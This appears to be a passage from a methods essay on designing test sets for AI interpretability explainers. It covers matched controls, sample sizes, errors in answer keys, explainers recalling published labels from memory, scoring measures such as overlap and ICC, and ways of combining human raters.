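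Filtering with stronger adversaries also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Similarly, an explainer may seem to fail on a feature only because the answer it is marked against is doubtful. Phang and colleagues suggest that using several adversaries might spread the bias more evenly, but this would still favour disputed questions. A screen that doesn't use an explainer does not select for either problem. But it finds only the kinds of function that someone thought to search for, so results should be reported separately for each screen.

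### Readers and rules

The BERT study showed that a single reader will see some pattern in about a third of random sets of sentences, so one person's label is weak evidence that a reading is obvious. A reasonable standard would be for at least four of five readers to give the same reading independently. Recording the share of readers who find the actual function would also give each case a difficulty rating.

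Selecting features that people misread makes people look worse on the finished set than they are. Those readers' labels therefore can't serve as a human baseline. A fairer baseline would come from new people who receive everything the explainers receive.

The rule for a feature's actual function has to predict its activations on text that wasn't used to write the rule. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for writing labels and for scoring them, with about 500,000 tokens in each set, and a test author could split a text collection the same way. The author also has to run the model exactly as the SAE requires. When Chen recomputed the values of GPT-2 features on stored examples, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.98 with the marker that opens a text and only 0.08 without it. An author who left out the marker could write an answer key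 for behaviour that the feature doesn't normally show.

Another check is to repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for interpretability in general. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT and found that several components of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier also did better than chance. In a randomised GPT-2, a screen for position would probably still find something, because the model adds position vectors to its input. "Position" could be a correct label there, but it would describe the architecture rather than anything the model had learned.

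### Matched controls

If every case in a test set is a position feature, an explainer can get full marks by always answering "position". Adding layout and suppression features lowers that explainer's score, but the set still rewards one that has learned to always reject the topic as the explanation. Controls, for which the topic is the correct explanation, remove that reward, especially if each case and its control are scored as one item that an explainer passes only by labelling both correctly.

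| Explainer | Cases correct | Controls correct | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the obvious reading | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers "position" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks one of the two at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Correct on 80% of each, independently | 80% | 80% | 64% |

An explainer that ignores the evidence and answers "position" with probability q passes q(1 − q) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%.

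The best controls would also pass the original screen. A feature that fires only on place names might do so, and pairing it with the invented dateline feature would reveal whether an explainer only computes the correlation.

Half of such a test set consists of counterintuitive cases, surely a far larger share than in a real model, so accuracy on these cases should be reported separately from accuracy on the rest. Suppose that 5% of a model's features are counterintuitive. An explainer that gets 60% of these and 95% of the rest right is correct on 93.3% of all features. One that gets only 10% of them right, but 98% of the rest, is correct on 93.6%. The second explainer is better for getting the most correct labels overall, but the first is better for finding surprises in a model.

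### Evidence that can settle the answer

An explainer can fairly lose marks only if it had evidence against the obvious reading. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it lead to different distributions of data:

θ ≠ θ′  ⟹  P_θ ≠ P_θ′

Méloux and colleagues argue that many questions in interpretability fail this condition. Several incompatible explanations fit the same observations, they say, and choosing between them depends on untested assumptions. In a test case, θ is the obvious reading, θ′ is the actual function, and the data are what the tester shows the explainer. If both predict the data equally well, a wrong answer reflects the explainer's assumptions rather than a failure of reasoning.

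A few weaker examples would rule out "place names" as an explanation of the dateline feature. Place names make up 40% of the tokens it fires on, so five of those tokens drawn at random would all be place names only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The explainer also needs each token's position in its document, which common formats don't show. Neuronpedia's stored examples for one GPT-2 SAE are 17-token excerpts, and Chen found that the feature's highest value falls on the middle token in 91% of them.

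A tester can check whether the evidence is sufficient by giving it to people with both labels in random order and asking which label fits. If careful people can't choose correctly, the tester should add more examples or drop the case. Running each explainer twice also helps.

| Evidence | What a wrong, obvious label suggests |
|---|---|
| Top examples only | The explainer expects what people expect, which may be reasonable |
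| Top examples, weaker examples, hard negatives and positions | The explainer overlooked or discounted evidence against the obvious reading |

The difference between the two runs shows how much the extra evidence changes the explanation. Explainers that design their own experiments need a different test, in which each gets the same starting examples and the same number of model runs. An explainer could still fail because it doesn't come up with a useful experiment, but finding evidence is part of its task.

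### How many cases

If an explainer's true accuracy is p and the set contains n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an explainer scores 50% on 20 cases, the margin of error is 22 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. OpenAI's set of 19 neuron puzzles is about this size. The margin falls to 10 points with 100 cases and 5 points with 400.

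Comparing two explainers takes more cases than measuring one. To detect a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, each explainer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 60% and 75%, this is 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 cases. The formula assumes that each explainer labels its own sample. Usually both would label the same features, and then only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the better explainer alone is right on 20% of cases and the worse one alone on 5%, about 85 shared cases are enough. If their errors are independent, these percentages are 30% and 15%, and sharing the cases doesn't reduce the number each explainer must label.

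Related features can make a test set's effective size much smaller than its number of cases. For example, an explainer that correctly explains one of two dense features with opposite directions will probably get the other right too. If 100 cases fall into ten families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of cases is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 36, and the margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to 16. The same effort is better used on more families, layers and models, with fewer features from each.

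The early steps also have to process many more features than the final set contains. If one screened feature in five was kept, which is only a guess, 150 cases would require screening 750 features. With five readers per feature, that would take 3,750 human labels, and the controls would add to that total.

### Errors in the answer key

Published labels would provide an answer key with much less work, but they contain many errors. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained models to describe the SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, with Neuronpedia's labels as the reference. GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer against the reference, and the researchers then read 100 answers that it had scored zero.

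| Main reason for the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference label was vague or wrong | 43.5% |
| The explainer made a mistake | 27.7% |
| The feature fires too rarely to characterise | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 mini misjudged a good answer | 11% |

Counting the rare features as explainer errors, which is defensible, would raise the explainer's share to about 46%. Either way, the test caused more than half of the zeros. One of the features fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The reference described it as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the trained explainer correctly named comparisons and contrasts. The explainer scored zero for naming a pattern in the wording instead of a topic, which is what a counterintuitive case should reward.

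The analysis covers only scores of zero, so it misses the opposite error, in which an explainer repeats a wrong reference label and gets full marks. That error seems likely for explainers trained on the same kind of labels. If the answer key for a set of counterintuitive cases incorrectly marks the obvious reading as wrong in 10% of them, a perfect explainer can score only 90%, and one that always rejects the obvious reading gets marks it didn't earn.

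Labels by human experts are better, but they also need checking. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component does in a circuit, a group of components that carry out a task together. They compared its answers with six published analyses, and at first it appeared to do about as well as the human researchers. Some of the disagreements turned out to be errors in the published labels. One paper had described an attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. However, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples of general text. In another circuit, which tracks the contents of boxes, several heads did not consistently match the published description.

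The 42% shows that the label does not hold on wider text, just as a neuron's apparent topic can change with the text collection. The original paper may still be right about its own task, which used sentences of one fixed form. An answer key should therefore state the range of text on which its author tested each rule, and the test should use only text from that range.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no answer key. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where each head looks (KQ), and separately those that determine what it writes (OV), and measure how far the next-token probabilities move:

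distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities do not change. An explainer that sorts heads into groups scores well if heads in the same group are close together and far from heads in other groups. Scores range from −1 to 1. In the five circuits where the researchers tried this, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree better with the experts' groupings.

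This measure can't replace the answer key for feature labels, because it checks how components are grouped, not whether their labels are correct. An explainer could put all the neurons that suppress years into one group, call them "neurons that predict years" and still score well. The measure might help a test author find matched families of components, but the researchers offer it only as a proof of concept.

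### Answers that the explainer already knows

An explainer can also get the right answer by recalling it. One of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When asked about this circuit without any experimental results, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the circuit's components, including their layer and head numbers, and what each one does. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also recalled the published findings. This recall was not obvious from the agent's work, because its output didn't mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still contained mistakes.

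To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's success, since no amount of noise would have lowered accuracy that came only from memory. Below 0.7, either memory or the remaining signal could explain the steady accuracy.

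A simpler version for features is to give the explainer one feature's name and another feature's evidence. If it still describes the named feature, it is reciting a memorized label. Neuronpedia's labels are public and indexed by layer and number, so the explainer should normally not receive these identifiers. Features from a newly trained SAE have no published labels to memorize, and keeping part of the test set private protects that part for longer.

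An explainer may guess well even on a case it has never encountered. For example, Claude could propose an algorithm close to the published one for the box-tracking circuit without running anything. Testing the explainer with no evidence, after telling it only what kind of feature to expect, would show how well it can score by guessing.

### Scoring the labels

A language model can compare each answer with the key, but it has to be strict. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used a judge whose prompt gave "jazz musicians and concerts" four points out of five when the correct answer was "music". On that scale, "cooking ingredients at the start of a list item" would probably earn nearly full marks for the invented recipe feature, which responds to any hyphenated list. In a validation test with 100 pairs of answers, the judge and one human annotator had exactly the same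 preference on 64 pairs and opposite preferences on only three. That agreement is good enough for averages, but shaky for deciding whether an explainer passed a particular case.

A safer method is to use the label to predict the feature's values and then measure how good the predictions are. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this purpose with two sanity checks. One check removes a random half of the inputs that a correct label covers, and the other doubles the number it covers. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They illustrate the problem with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets.

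| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron fires on pets, the label "animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", and "dog" has the same perfect precision. Only "pet" has a perfect overlap, which is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Overlap passed both checks, as did F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Plain accuracy failed both, because most inputs neither fit the label nor activate the neuron. For the dateline feature, the label "place names" has an accuracy of 88%, but an F1 of 0.40 and an overlap of 0.25.

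Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, because neither check replaces the correct label with a different idea. Oikarinen and colleagues also note that tests on text written from a label tend to favour narrow labels, because the text doesn't contain everything the label covers.

Scores also depend heavily on which passages the tester happens to draw. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the features of two models repeatedly, changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the label. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, on all four measures they tried. They summarise reliability with the intraclass correlation, where σ² stands for variance:

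ICC = σ²_between features / (σ²_between features + σ²_within features)

An ICC of 1 means each feature always gets the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the draw changed, the ICC in Pythia-160M was about 0 for simulation and purity, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. For simulation, purity and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

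An ICC can also be low because the features really are similar in quality, so these figures don't prove that the scores would be mostly noise in a more varied set. Averages were steadier than individual scores, but this helps less here because a test set needs a verdict on each case. Testing every explainer's labels on the same separating inputs makes the comparison fairer, and repeating the test with a second set of inputs would show how many verdicts change. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. They also ask researchers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability.

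*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes three controls that need few resources and would suit a test set. The first scores each feature with another feature's label, which gives a floor. The second scores the same labels on a second draw of passages, and the third repeats the scoring on the first draw. Together, the last two separate differences caused by the choice of passages from the scorer's inconsistency.

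The passages must not give the answer away either. Counting marked words could beat the language models that read the labels, so Chen gave the silent passages the same patterns of marks as the firing ones. The counting rule's score fell from 0.97 to 0.50, which is chance, while the score of a Llama model that read the labels barely changed. The model had apparently not been relying on counting marked words, but the original test could not have shown this.

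Chen's advice to report how well a label predicts values within each passage is especially relevant to position features. A topic label can correlate fairly well with a feature's values just by identifying the passages in which the feature is active, whereas almost all of the correlation for a label such as "starts of sentences" has to come from picking the right tokens within each passage. Reporting the between-passage and within-passage results separately keeps a topic label from looking better than it is.

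### Human raters

People can help check whether a label covers a text, but when a concept is rare, their wrong marks can outnumber their correct ones. In a study of image networks, Oikarinen and colleagues found that crowd workers misjudged about 13% of images, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 inputs, one rater with that error rate would find about 9 of the 10 and wrongly mark about 129 others.

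Bayes' rule combines raters' answers about a rare concept more accurately than a majority vote. If the concept is present in 1% of inputs and two of three raters report it, a majority vote counts it as present, but the probability that it is present is only about 6%. If all three report it, the probability is about 75%. Using a cheap vision model to improve the starting estimate for each image cut the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy to about a fifth.

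They saved more by choosing which images to rate. Images that strongly activate a neuron and probably contain the concept affect the correlation most, so they sampled those more often and gave each one a smaller weight to compensate. This cut the number of ratings by a factor of about 30. Together, the two methods reduced the cost of their main study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

The same weighting would let a test author concentrate on separating inputs and still measure accuracy on ordinary text. Among 1,000 tokens, the dateline feature has 120 separating inputs and 880 others. An author could test 60 of each, count each separating input as 2 tokens and each of the others as about 14.7, and recover the label's 88% accuracy on all 1,000 tokens.

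### Functions that people can check

The main objection to such a test set is that it covers only features whose function people can state and verify. Models may also have features that track something no human language has a word for. An explainer could pass every case and still describe such a feature with the nearest familiar concept, and no test with a human answer key would detect the error.

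The objection is sound, and more cases of the same kind would not answer it. An explainer that made no mistakes on 100 independent cases would probably have an error rate below 3% (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) on similar cases. That limit doesn't apply to features whose rule nobody can state, because the procedure excludes all of them. The staged deceptions in the diamond story have the same limitation.

Failing a test is more informative than passing one. Suppose an explainer has enough evidence for "the first ten tokens" and labels the matched control correctly, but still answers "place names". A bias towards what people expect has then outweighed the evidence, even on a feature that people can understand, so there is little reason to trust the explainer on stranger features. A test set can therefore expose this bias, but it can't prove that the bias is absent.

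Two extensions would narrow the gap. One is to score predictions even where there is no answer key. Anyone can measure a feature's values on new text, so an explainer could be scored on how well it predicts them, even if nobody could check its description by reading examples. This fits the view of Méloux and colleagues that an explanation is useful insofar as it supports prediction and control. But a description might predict well because the simulator can use it in a way that people can't, and then it would be of little help to them.

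The other extension is to vary how natural the rules are. Written puzzles could range from familiar concepts to arbitrary combinations, such as words that follow a comma and have an odd number of letters. Each rule would be easy to check, but few readers would think of the stranger ones. If an explainer's accuracy fell as the rules became less natural, even with enough evidence to identify them, that would be good reason to expect worse results on features that human words don't describe. Unchanged accuracy would be only mildly encouraging, because even the oddest of these rules is made of human concepts.
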